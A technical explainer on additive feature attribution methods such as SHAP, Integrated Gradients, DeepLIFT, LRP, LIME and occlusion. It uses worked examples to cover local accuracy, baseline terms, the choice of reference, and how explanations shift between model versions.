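# Local accuracy and baseline terms in additive feature attribution: comparing explanations across model versions

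## What does an additive explanation say about one prediction?

Additive feature attribution methods explain single outputs of machine-learning models. A model here is a function f that takes a list of values, called features, and returns a number. For a bank's credit model, the features might include an applicant's age, the size of the loan and the number of open bank accounts. The number the model returns for one applicant, such as a probability of default, is a prediction. An explanation assigns each feature i a number φ_i, called an attribution, as its contribution to that prediction. An additive explanation also has a baseline term, φ_0, which belongs to no feature. The baseline term and all the attributions should add up to the prediction.

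A linear model hardly needs a separate explanation, because it has one coefficient per feature, which shows that feature's influence. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) and deep neural networks perform too many operations to be read this way. They also note that the obvious contribution of feature i in a linear model, its coefficient times its value (β_i x_i), implicitly compares that value with zero, which is an odd standard for a person's height or age. But some standard is unavoidable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause.

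A model with two features is enough to show how the parts fit together. Let version A be

f_A(x1, x2) = 1 + 2·x1 + x2,

and let the case to explain be x = (1, 1), where the prediction is 4. For comparison, take the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each with equal weight. These four inputs are the reference, the set whose values stand in for features that the explanation treats as absent. Model A outputs 4, 2, 0 and −2 on them, which averages to 1, and this average is the baseline term. Many authors, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan among them, use the word "baseline" for the comparison input itself. The two things differ in kind: the reference consists of inputs, and the baseline term is an output.

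### The additive form and its two basic properties

The standard statement of the form comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP method (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They treat an explanation as a second, much simpler model g, whose inputs are switches:

g(z') = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z'_i, with the sum running over i = 1, …, M.

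Each switch z'_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and M is the number of switches. A mapping h_x converts a setting of the switches into an input for the original model. In a text classifier that works on word counts, a switch at 1 keeps a word's count and a switch at 0 sets the count to zero. In an image classifier, one switch may control a patch of pixels, and turning it off replaces the patch with an average of its surroundings. x' is the setting that corresponds to the input being explained.

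The form by itself guarantees very little, since any numbers at all could take the place of the φ's. Lundberg and Lee therefore add requirements. The first is local accuracy:

f(x) = g(x') = φ_0 + Σ φ_i x'_i.

Local accuracy requires the baseline term and the attributions of the features present to sum exactly to the model's output for this case. Model A's output at (1, 1) is 4. With a baseline term of 1, attributions of 2 and 1 meet the requirement, and attributions of 1 and 1 fall short by 1. Local accuracy does not determine how the total is divided, so attributions of 1 and 2 also satisfy the requirement, even though x1 has the larger coefficient and both features are equally far from their reference average.

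The second requirement is missingness: if x'_i = 0, then φ_i = 0. For example, a word that does not occur in a document gets an attribution of zero for the document's classification. Local accuracy does not guarantee this, because φ_i is multiplied by x'_i = 0 and can therefore take any value without changing the sum. In a data table with no missing values, every x'_i is 1 for the case being explained, so missingness has no effect. A third property, consistency, compares two models. Together, the three properties allow only one set of attributions for a given mapping h_x.

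Local accuracy has several other names, because researchers arrived at it from different directions:

- Completeness is the name that Sundararajan and colleagues use. Their attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference, which is the same equation with the baseline term on the other side.
- Summation-to-delta comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, who introduced DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. The "delta" is the difference between the network's output and its output on a reference input.
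- Conservation goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method passes the output back through a network one layer at a time and keeps the total the same at every layer, so that the shares of the input pixels sum to f(x) itself, without a separate baseline term.
- Efficiency is the term in game theory, where it means that the players share out the whole of what they earned together.

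In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat local accuracy, completeness and efficiency as one property and show that summation-to-delta and layer-wise conservation each imply it.

### Value functions: the output when only some features are known

To divide the total, a method needs the model's output when some features are missing. Most models cannot produce this directly because they require a value for every feature. The method therefore uses a value function v(S), which assigns an output to the case where only the features in the set S are known. When every feature is known, v(S) is the prediction f(x), and when none are known, it is the baseline term φ_0. For any other set, v(S) depends on how the method fills in the absent features.

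The marginal value function, sometimes called interventional, takes values for the absent features from the reference, regardless of the values of the known features. For each reference point, it builds a hybrid input that combines the known features of the explained case with the remaining features of the reference point. It then averages the model's output over all the hybrid inputs. For model A, this gives four values.

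| Known features | Hybrid inputs | Outputs of model A | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 4, 2, 0, −2 | 1 |
| x1 | (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1), (1, −1) | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 3 |
| x2 | (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 1) | 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) four times | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 |

The conditional value function v(S) is the expected output among cases that share the known feature values. If only x1 = 1 is known, the matching reference points are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with outputs 4 and 2, so the value is their average, 3. The marginal value function gives the same results for x1 and x2 because the two features are independent in this reference. When features depend on each other, the two functions generally give different values.

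### The Shapley formula

The rise in v when a feature becomes known can depend on which features were already known, so crediting each feature with that rise can give different results for different orders. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the product f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, explained at (1, 1) against the single reference input (0, 0). Revealing x1 first adds nothing, since 1 times 0 is 0, and revealing x2 afterwards adds 1. If x2 is revealed first, x1 gets all the credit instead.

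The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing gains among players in a cooperative game, resolves this by averaging over all orders. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit that he or she brings to each possible group of colleagues. With features as the employees and v(S) as the profit, the formula is

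φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark denotes a factorial. The second bracket is the rise in v when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is a weight, and counting explains it. There are M! orders in which to reveal M features. In |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! of them, exactly the members of S come before i: one can arrange the members of S in |S|! ways, then place i, then arrange the remaining features in (M − |S| − 1)! ways. The weight is therefore the probability that a random order reveals exactly S before i. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the two one-feature sets has weight 1/6, and the two-feature set has weight 1/3, which makes 1 in total.

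Shapley values satisfy local accuracy because the changes in v sum to the same total in every order. As features become known one at a time, v goes from φ_0 with nothing known to f(x) with everything known, and each change is assigned to the feature just added. The changes therefore sum to f(x) − φ_0 in any order, and so do the Shapley values, which are each feature's average change over all orders.

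For model A there are only two orders. If x1 comes first, v goes from 1 to 3 to 4, a rise of 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. If x2 comes first, v goes from 1 to 2 to 4, with the same rise for each feature. The average rises are φ_1 = 2 and φ_2 = 1, so the full explanation is 4 = 1 + 2 + 1. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model as φ_i = β_i(x_i − μ_i), where μ_i is the feature's reference average. Both reference averages are 0 here, so the formula gives the same attributions, 2·(1 − 0) = 2 and 1·(1 − 0) = 1. The baseline term is 1 + 2μ_1 + μ_2, which equals the model's constant of 1 when both averages are 0.

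In the product model, each feature gets 1/2, the average of 0 and 1. These add up to the prediction of 1, as they must. But with only x1 switched on, the explanation g returns 1/2, while the value function gives 0. An additive explanation of a model with interactions matches the value function when all switches are on and when all are off, but it can be wrong at every setting in between. For model A, which has no interactions, g is also correct at the intermediate settings, where it returns 3 and 2.

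Exact calculation requires the value of v for every subset of the M features. That is 2^M values, or more than a million for 20 features. Software therefore either uses the structure of a particular kind of model or samples some of the orders or subsets. Sampling adds random error to the attributions.

### Marginal or conditional: two explanations of one prediction

The choice between the two value functions can change an explanation considerably. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a minimal example in which the model is f(x1, x2) = x1, so its output does not depend on x2. The two features are always equal, and they take the values 0 and 1 with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the marginal form gives x1 an attribution of 1/2 and x2 an attribution of 0. The conditional form gives each of them 1/4, because learning x2 reveals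 x1. In both cases the baseline term is 1/2 and the explanation sums to 1.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional form is wrong for this purpose. They argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, so to measure the effect of one input, one should set it and leave the others undisturbed, as the marginal form does. They were criticizing Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP, which used conditional expectations and treated marginal ones as an approximation under an assumption of independent features. On this view, SHAP should have been defined with marginal expectations.

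If two features always agree in the data, the marginal form still evaluates the model on hybrid inputs in which they disagree, and a model's output on inputs that never occur may mean little. The conditional form avoids these hybrids but is hard to compute. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet. Hardly anyone in a data set has exactly that height, so there is almost nothing to average over, and one has to fit another model to estimate the expectation.

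In the 2020 paper, Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the use, and they test both on two tasks. For the first, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. Replacing features in the marginal order lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than in the conditional order. This result nearly follows from the algebra, since the log-odds are linear in the features and β_i(x_i − μ_i) is exactly the change that the substitution produces. It does confirm that marginal attributions describe how the model itself works. To test how well attributions describe the data, they took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted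 a sparse linear model. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shares credit among correlated genes, some of which the fitted model had dropped.

Model A shows the same split. Suppose the reference consisted only of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The baseline term would still be 1, and the marginal attributions would still be 2 and 1. Under the conditional form, however, knowing either feature would determine the other, so v would rise from 1 to 4 at the first step in both orders, and each feature would receive 1.5. The attributions differ even though the model, the prediction and the baseline term are the same.

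Developers retrain deployed models on new data, change their design, and replace version A with version B. We can see the new prediction for a given case immediately. At (1, 1), for example, it may still be 4, or it may be 5. The baseline term and the two attributions that add up to it may also have changed, in the same direction or in opposite directions. What can we infer about the change in the explanation from the change in the prediction?

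## Which attribution methods add up exactly, and to what?

Inferring a changed explanation from a changed prediction requires local accuracy, which means that the parts of an explanation sum to the prediction. Without it, a change in the prediction does not determine even the total change in the parts. Many popular methods sum exactly, but others match the prediction only approximately or under special conditions. The exact methods also use different baselines: an average output, the output at one chosen input, or zero.

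The product model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, explained at (1, 1) with the reference (0, 0), is a good test case because its whole output comes from the interaction between the two features. Shapley values divide this interaction equally between them.

### Linear and generalized additive models

A linear model f(x) = b + Σ β_i x_i has two exact decompositions. The first uses the intercept b as the baseline term and attributes β_i x_i to feature i. The second, the centred form, uses b + Σ β_i μ_i as the baseline term and attributes the marginal Shapley value β_i(x_i − μ_i) to feature i.

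Centred attributions generally don't add up to the model's output when the baseline term is the intercept b, but Lundberg and Lee's SHAP paper makes this mistake for linear models by printing them with φ_0 = b. For example, the model 1 + 2·x1 + x2 has an output of 4 at (1, 1). If the reference averages are 0.5 and 0, the centred attributions are 1 and 1, so the baseline term must be 2. With b = 1 instead, the explanation sums to 3. The printed formula is correct only when Σ β_i μ_i is zero, for example when all the features have an average of zero.

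A generalized additive model replaces each term β_i x_i of a linear model with a curve s_i(x_i), so that f(x) = b + Σ s_i(x_i). Because each curve depends on only one feature, learning feature i under the marginal value function changes v by s_i(x_i) minus the average of s_i over the reference, regardless of the order in which features are learned. This difference is the feature's Shapley value, and the baseline term is b plus the averages of all the curves. Software usually shifts the curves so that each averages zero over the training data, which makes the intercept equal to the average output over that data. The attributions and baseline add up to the output on the model's additive scale, which for a logistic model is the log-odds, not the probability.

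### Kernel SHAP and permutation sampling

For models without such a simple structure, Kernel SHAP turns the Shapley formula into a regression. It evaluates v for many settings of the M switches and fits the additive explanation g to the results by weighted least squares. A setting with s features switched on has the weight

π(s) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ],

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. With four features, a setting with one or three features on has a weight of 1/4, and a setting with two has a weight of 1/8. At s = 0 and s = M the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so the regression must fit these two settings exactly. This imposes two constraints:

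φ_0 = v(no features) and φ_0 + Σ φ_i = f(x).

Software can avoid infinite weights by fixing φ_0 in advance and expressing one attribution as the total minus the others. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all settings returns the Shapley values. They also found that regression on a sample of settings needs fewer model evaluations than direct sampling to reach similar accuracy.

In the product model, φ_0 is 0 and the two attributions must sum to 1. When only one feature is switched on, v is 0, while g is φ_1 for x1 alone and φ_2 for x2 alone. The regression therefore minimizes ½φ_1² + ½φ_2² subject to φ_1 + φ_2 = 1, which gives 1/2 each. If a random sample contains the x1 setting three times and the x2 setting once, the regression instead minimizes 3φ_1² + φ_2² under the same constraint, which gives φ_1 = 1/4 and φ_2 = 3/4. Each attribution is then wrong by 1/4, but the errors have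 opposite signs and the total is still exactly 1.

Permutation sampling draws random orders of the features and averages the rise in v when each feature is added. In any one order, the rises sum to f(x) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, because the intermediate values of v cancel. The attributions therefore add up to exactly this difference after any number of draws, even one. For the product model, three draws with x1 first and one with x2 first again give attributions of 1/4 and 3/4.

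Exactness depends on using the same orders for all features. Shapley sampling values, an older method, estimate each feature's attribution from a separate draw of orders. One set of orders might then give x1 an attribution of 3/4 while another gives x2 3/4, for a total of 1.5. A smaller mismatch can arise if a program draws one reference input along with each order. The attributions then sum to f(x) minus the average output on the inputs drawn, which may differ from the average output over the whole reference.

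### TreeSHAP

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an exact algorithm for tree ensembles that is fast enough to make sampling unnecessary. The calculation of v(S) for one tree starts at the root. At a split on a feature in S, it follows the branch that the case takes. At a split on a feature outside S, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training samples that went each way.

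TreeSHAP sends all the sets S through the tree together instead of repeating this for each one. At each node it records the proportion of sets of each size that would arrive there. It needs the sizes because the Shapley weights depend on them. This reduces the running time from the order of T·L·2^M to T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the maximum depth. Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features takes 0.08 seconds to explain. The Shapley values of a sum of functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately and add the results. Apart from rounding, the attributions sum to the prediction minus the ensemble's expected output.

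### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed for neural networks, uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. It follows a straight line from one reference input r to x and accumulates the gradient along the way:

φ_i = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (r + α(x − r)) dα.

The baseline term is f(r). To see why the sum is exact, let F(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line from r to x. By the chain rule, the derivative of F is Σ (x_i − r_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, which is the sum of the integrands. Integrating it from 0 to 1 gives F(1) − F(0), which equals f(x) − f(r).

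The proof requires a continuous function whose gradient is well behaved almost everywhere. Networks of sigmoids, pooling operations and ReLUs (units that output max(0, x)) meet this condition. Decision trees do not, because their output is flat between splits and jumps at them. Their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and captures none of the change in output.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over m steps. In the product model, the gradient with respect to x1 at step k is k/m, so each feature receives (m + 1)/(2m). With 20 steps, the total is 1.05 instead of 1, and with 300 steps it is about 1.003. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. They advise developers to compare the sum of the attributions with f(x) − f(r) and to add steps if the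 two differ.

Attributions averaged over several reference inputs add up to f(x) minus the mean prediction on those inputs, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) sets out. Expected Gradients and GradientSHAP estimate this average by drawing a random reference input and a random point on the line between it and x for each gradient. With a finite number of draws, their totals are generally approximate.

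### DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and gradient × input

A unit in a neural network adds a constant, called its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs. Methods that work backwards through the network differ in what they do with this constant, which belongs to no input.

DeepLIFT removes the bias by subtraction. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input r, and the bias is the same in both. In a linear layer, the change in a unit is therefore the weighted sum of the changes in its inputs. For a nonlinear unit with one input, the Rescale rule uses a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input. Chaining the weights and multipliers back through the layers gives attributions that sum exactly to f(x) − f(r), if the software applies a suitable rule to every operation in the network.

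Gradient × input assigns each feature the attribution φ_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling the input by any positive factor α scales the output by the same factor, so f(αx) = α·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x), so the attributions sum exactly to the output, with a baseline term of zero. Bias-free ReLU networks are generally nonlinear, so Sarpong and Commey's statement that the method is complete only for linear models is too narrow. A linear model also needs a zero intercept for the attributions to sum to f(x) itself.

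When a ReLU network has biases, its gradient × input attributions no longer add up to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, max(0, x − 10). At x = 12 the output is 2, but gradient × input attributes 12 to x and leaves −10 for the bias. DeepLIFT, with x = 0 as the reference, attributes 2 to x. Gradient × input attributes 0 to x just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output hardly changes. FullGrad, a later method, restores the total by adding the bias contributions. In the product model, which is not a ReLU network, gradient × input gives 1 + 1 = 2, as does Integrated Gradients with a single step.

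Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back in shares called relevances, which sum to the class score in every layer, as *What is relevant in a text document?* sets out. The basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j [ z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ] · R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above and z_ij is the value of unit i times its weight in unit j. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents the method as a generalization of linear models, whose inputs contribute w_i x_i each. A linear model has an intercept as well, however, and the relevances are supposed to sum to the whole of f(x).

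For version A, 1 + 2·x1 + x2, the output at (1, 1) is 4, with input terms of 2 and 1 and a bias of 1. If the denominator contains only the input terms, the relevances are 8/3 and 4/3, which sum to 4 because the rule distributes the bias across the inputs in proportion to their terms. If the denominator also includes the bias, the inputs receive 2 and 1, and the bias receives the remaining 1.

Many applications also add a small number ε to the denominator, because a denominator near zero would make the shares very large, but ε absorbs some of the relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε = 1 in the classification layer of networks that classify tissue images. With this setting, input terms that sum to 3 receive only three quarters of the relevance.

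### LIME and occlusion

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits an additive explanation to the model's outputs on perturbed inputs, as Kernel SHAP does. LIME gives more weight to inputs that resemble the explained case and may penalize complicated explanations. But its weights are finite, so the explanation's terms need not add up exactly to f(x), the model's output for that case. Lundberg and Lee conclude that LIME's heuristic choice of weights violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

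With all four settings of the product model weighted equally and no penalty, least squares gives

g = −1/4 + ½·z'_1 + ½·z'_2.

At (1, 1) this explanation returns 3/4, while the model returns 1. The intercept is −1/4, although the model's output at the reference is 0. A larger weight on the explained case narrows the gap, but no finite weight closes it.

Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its reference value and records the fall in the output:

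φ_i = f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by r_i).

In the product model, replacing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each feature has an attribution of 1. The attributions sum to 2, but the output changes by only 1, because each feature receives full credit for the interaction. The Shapley value would divide that credit between them.

The total can also be too small. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network that computes min(x1 + x2, 1). At (1, 1), setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives 0 and 0. Yet the output at (0, 0) is 0, so the two inputs together account for a change of 1. With two features, the discrepancy is

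(φ_1 + φ_2) − [f(x) − f(r)] = f(x1, x2) − f(r1, x2) − f(x1, r2) + f(r1, r2).

The right-hand side measures the interaction between the features. It is 1 for the product, −1 for the saturated network and 0 for any additive model. In an additive model, occlusion gives the same attributions as the marginal Shapley value with that reference input.

| Method | Baseline term | Do baseline term and attributions sum to f(x)? |
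|---|---|---|
| Linear or additive model, centred | Average output over the reference | Exactly, on the additive scale |
| Linear model, uncentred | Intercept | Exactly |
| Kernel SHAP | v(∅), the average output over the reference | Exactly, by constraint |
| Permutation sampling | v(∅), the average output over the reference | Exactly if all features share the same orders and reference inputs; otherwise approximately |
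| TreeSHAP | Expected output of the ensemble | Exactly, apart from rounding |
| Integrated Gradients | Output at the reference input | Up to numerical integration error |
| DeepLIFT | Output at the reference input | Exactly, if every operation has a suitable rule |
| LRP | Zero | Only if the rule spreads biases over the inputs and ε is zero |
| Gradient × input | Zero | In ReLU networks without biases |
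| LIME | Fitted intercept | Approximately |
| Occlusion | Output at the reference input | Only if the interactions cancel or are absent |

### What a sum check cannot detect

Adding up an explanation's terms and comparing the total with the prediction takes almost no effort. A mismatch can reveal faults such as too few integration steps, an operation without a DeepLIFT rule, or a baseline term left over from an older model. A match is much weaker evidence. Sarpong and Commey list the check as a way to evaluate attributions but call it trivial for methods that satisfy completeness as an axiom.

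Local accuracy fixes only the total, so incorrect attributions can pass a sum check. For the product model, attributions of 7 and −6 pass because they sum to the required 1. Adding the discrepancy to a single entry makes any incorrect set pass. Kernel SHAP similarly guarantees a correct total through its constraint, so a sum check cannot reveal its sampling error, however large. The same is true of permutation sampling with shared orders.

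Even without sampling error, two exact methods can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. They regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. Integrating along a curved path instead of a straight one would also preserve the total but change the shares. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, need axioms besides completeness to single out Integrated Gradients. They note that other work has found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

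Attributions can also add up correctly and still give a misleading comparison between models. The Saabas method for decision trees follows a case from the top of the tree to its leaf. At each split, it credits the feature used there with the change in the average output. The intermediate averages cancel when these changes are added, so the total is always right, but the method considers the features only in the order of the splits.

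Lundberg and colleagues test it on two small trees that estimate disease risk, with the four combinations of fever and cough equally common. The first tree returns 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else, and it splits on fever first. The second tree adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, and it splits on cough first. For a patient with both symptoms, the attributions are:

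| | First tree: fever | First tree: cough | Second tree: fever | Second tree: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |

Both methods' attributions sum to the difference between the average output and the prediction, which is 60 in the first tree (from 20 to 80) and 65 in the second (from 25 to 90). Cough has a larger effect in the second tree, yet its Saabas attribution falls from 40 to 25. This violates consistency, which requires that a feature's attribution not decrease when its contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of features. Someone using Saabas attributions to compare the two trees as old and new versions of a model would wrongly conclude that the new version relies less on cough.

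The problem affected software in general use. The boosted-tree package XGBoost used the Saabas method for its individual explanations at the time, according to *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Lundberg and Lee also used both Saabas and SHAP values to explain one XGBoost model's predictions for 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study, then grouped the participants by their attributions. The groups based on SHAP values accounted for more of the variation in cognitive scores, although each participant's attributions had the same total under both methods.

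Attributions can differ even between models that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two such networks:

max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2)) and max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2)).

At (3, 1), with the reference (0, 0), both networks output 1 and have a baseline term of 0. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. Both pairs sum to 1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks because it depends only on the function the network computes, a property called implementation invariance.

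In their taxonomy of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey compare 27 methods on nine axioms. Twelve satisfy completeness without conditions, four satisfy it conditionally and nine do not satisfy it in general. For the remaining two, the axiom does not apply. Of the twelve, only exact Shapley values and TreeSHAP also satisfy consistency without conditions. Part of the matrix reads:

| Method | Completeness | Unused feature gets zero | Implementation invariance | Consistency |
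|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kernel SHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Conditional |
| TreeSHAP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepLIFT | Yes | Yes | Conditional | No |
| LRP | Yes | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Gradient × input | Conditional | Yes | Yes | No |
| LIME | Conditional | Conditional | Yes | No |
| Occlusion | No | Conditional | Yes | No |

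Kernel SHAP's consistency is conditional because sampling error can reverse a small difference between two models. LIME is complete only with Kernel SHAP's weights.

Some entries in the matrix need qualification. LRP's "yes" for completeness applies to the pure conservation rule, with no stabilizer and with the biases spread over the inputs. Sarpong and Commey treat DeepLIFT's implementation invariance as dependent on the Rescale rule and the architecture, but the two networks above violate it even under the Rescale rule. TreeSHAP is implementation-invariant when it uses the marginal value function. In the variant that weights branches by training samples, two trees that compute the same function but order their splits differently can produce different attributions if the features are correlated.

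## What does the baseline term stand for, and why does it move between versions?

In SHAP and most other exact methods, the baseline term is the model's output on the reference, averaged if the reference contains more than one input. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and this baseline, so each attribution is part of a comparison with the reference. Sarpong and Commey sum up the reference's role in the question "Compared to what?" When version B replaces version A, the baseline can move because the model changed, the reference changed, or both did.

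### One prediction, two references

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained boosted decision trees on five features from LendingClub data to predict whether a borrower will default. They assumed a threshold that accepts 15% of applications and looked at a high-income applicant whom the model rejected with a score of 0.28. They explained this score twice, first against all applicants and then against only the accepted ones.

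| Reference | φ_0 | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

When the baseline is all applicants, her credit score, income and debt ratio appear to play no part in the rejection. But the threshold rejects 85% of all applicants, so this comparison is little help in explaining how she differs from the people who got loans. When the baseline is only the accepted applicants, all three features count against her. The baseline term is 0.09 lower than with all applicants, and the attributions are 0.09 higher in total.

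Merrick and Taly also prove that marginal Shapley values against a set of inputs are the averages of the values against each input in the set. These averages can hide large attributions of opposite sign. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the positive and negative attributions for the time of day largely cancelled out. Its average attribution was only 3 rentals for a prediction of 210, although it had the largest attribution in absolute value against more than 60% of the individual reference inputs.

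### Common choices of reference

The simplest reference is a fixed point, often a vector of zeros. It is easy to reproduce, but zero can be a meaningful value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a health model that uses blood sugar. A level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for "unknown". Integrated Gradients would also give blood sugar an attribution of zero for a patient whose level was zero, because the method multiplies by the difference x_i − r_i. For the same reason, a black reference image hides the contribution of black pixels.

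Sturmfels and colleagues compare several alternative baselines for images, each with its own assumption. Using a blurred copy of the image gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Using random noise treats neighbouring pixels as independent, which they are not. The image that differs most from the original still contains a lot of information about it, so it hardly represents the absence of information.

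To test these references, the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and measured how far the class score fell. References drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred reference did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that such tests partly reward a match between the reference's definition of "missing" and the test's. When the researchers instead removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the references performed about equally, and only slightly better than random rankings, and they did not name a best reference.

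A fixed reference point can also change unnoticed. Many developers standardize features by subtracting the training mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a vector of zeros stands for the average training case. Retraining on new data changes that average case.

The data mean is a common reference. AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability*, guidance for Amazon's SageMaker Clarify software, suggests an average instance built from the mean or median of each numerical feature and the most frequent value of each categorical one. The output for an average input generally differs from the average output. For example, if the model is x1·x2 and the data contain (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally often, the average output is 0.5, but the mean input is (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.25. The mean input also matches no case in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for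 Model Explanation*, use the same model and data to show that drawing the two features independently, which preserves each feature's distribution but not the link between them, also lowers the baseline term from 0.5 to 0.25.

A sample of the training data keeps that link, but its sampling error can be large at the usual reference size. In Merrick and Taly's bicycle example, the time of day had an attribution of −10 (95% confidence interval −36 to 15) when the reference was 100 randomly drawn inputs. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to 0.0 to 5.1. Merrick and Taly note that the official Kernel SHAP software issues a warning if the reference contains more than 100 inputs. If a team draws a fresh sample of 100 for each version, the baseline term and the attributions can therefore change noticeably even if the model stays the same.

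Sampling each feature evenly over its whole range avoids any dependence on the data, but it can fill the reference with implausible cases. Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000. The baseline term rose from 0.24 to 0.82, and capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, far more than any other feature. The person whose prediction was being explained had no capital gains, like more than 90% of the people in the data, while almost every artificial reference case had some.

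A comparison group can be chosen to fit the question that the explanation has to answer. To explain why an essay received a B+, Merrick and Taly would compare it with essays that received an A−, the next grade up. AWS suggests comparing a rejected college applicant with others from a similar demographic background. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and suggest a reference that matches the explained case on every feature the person cannot change. A rejected loan applicant's age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation covers only features the applicant can change.

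When comparing versions, who chooses the reference matters as much as which one they choose, because a reference computed by software can change without anyone deciding to change it. If the user of SageMaker Clarify supplies no reference, the software computes one by clustering the input dataset, so two versions explained on different datasets can have different references.

### The model part and the reference part

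To separate the two sources of change, one needs a mixed calculation: the new version on the old reference. Write φ_0(B, old) for version B's baseline term on that reference, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

Δφ_0 = [φ_0(B, old) − φ_0(A, old)] + [φ_0(B, new) − φ_0(B, old)].

The first bracket is the model part, in which only the model changes. The second is the reference part, in which only the reference changes. The two add up to Δφ_0 because φ_0(B, old) cancels. The same split works for each attribution:

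Δφ_i = [φ_i(B, old) − φ_i(A, old)] + [φ_i(B, new) − φ_i(B, old)].

Between the two disease trees of Lundberg and colleagues, the change in the baseline term has only a model part, because both trees use the same reference. The term rises from 20 to 25 because the second tree adds 10 points for a cough, which half the reference patients have.

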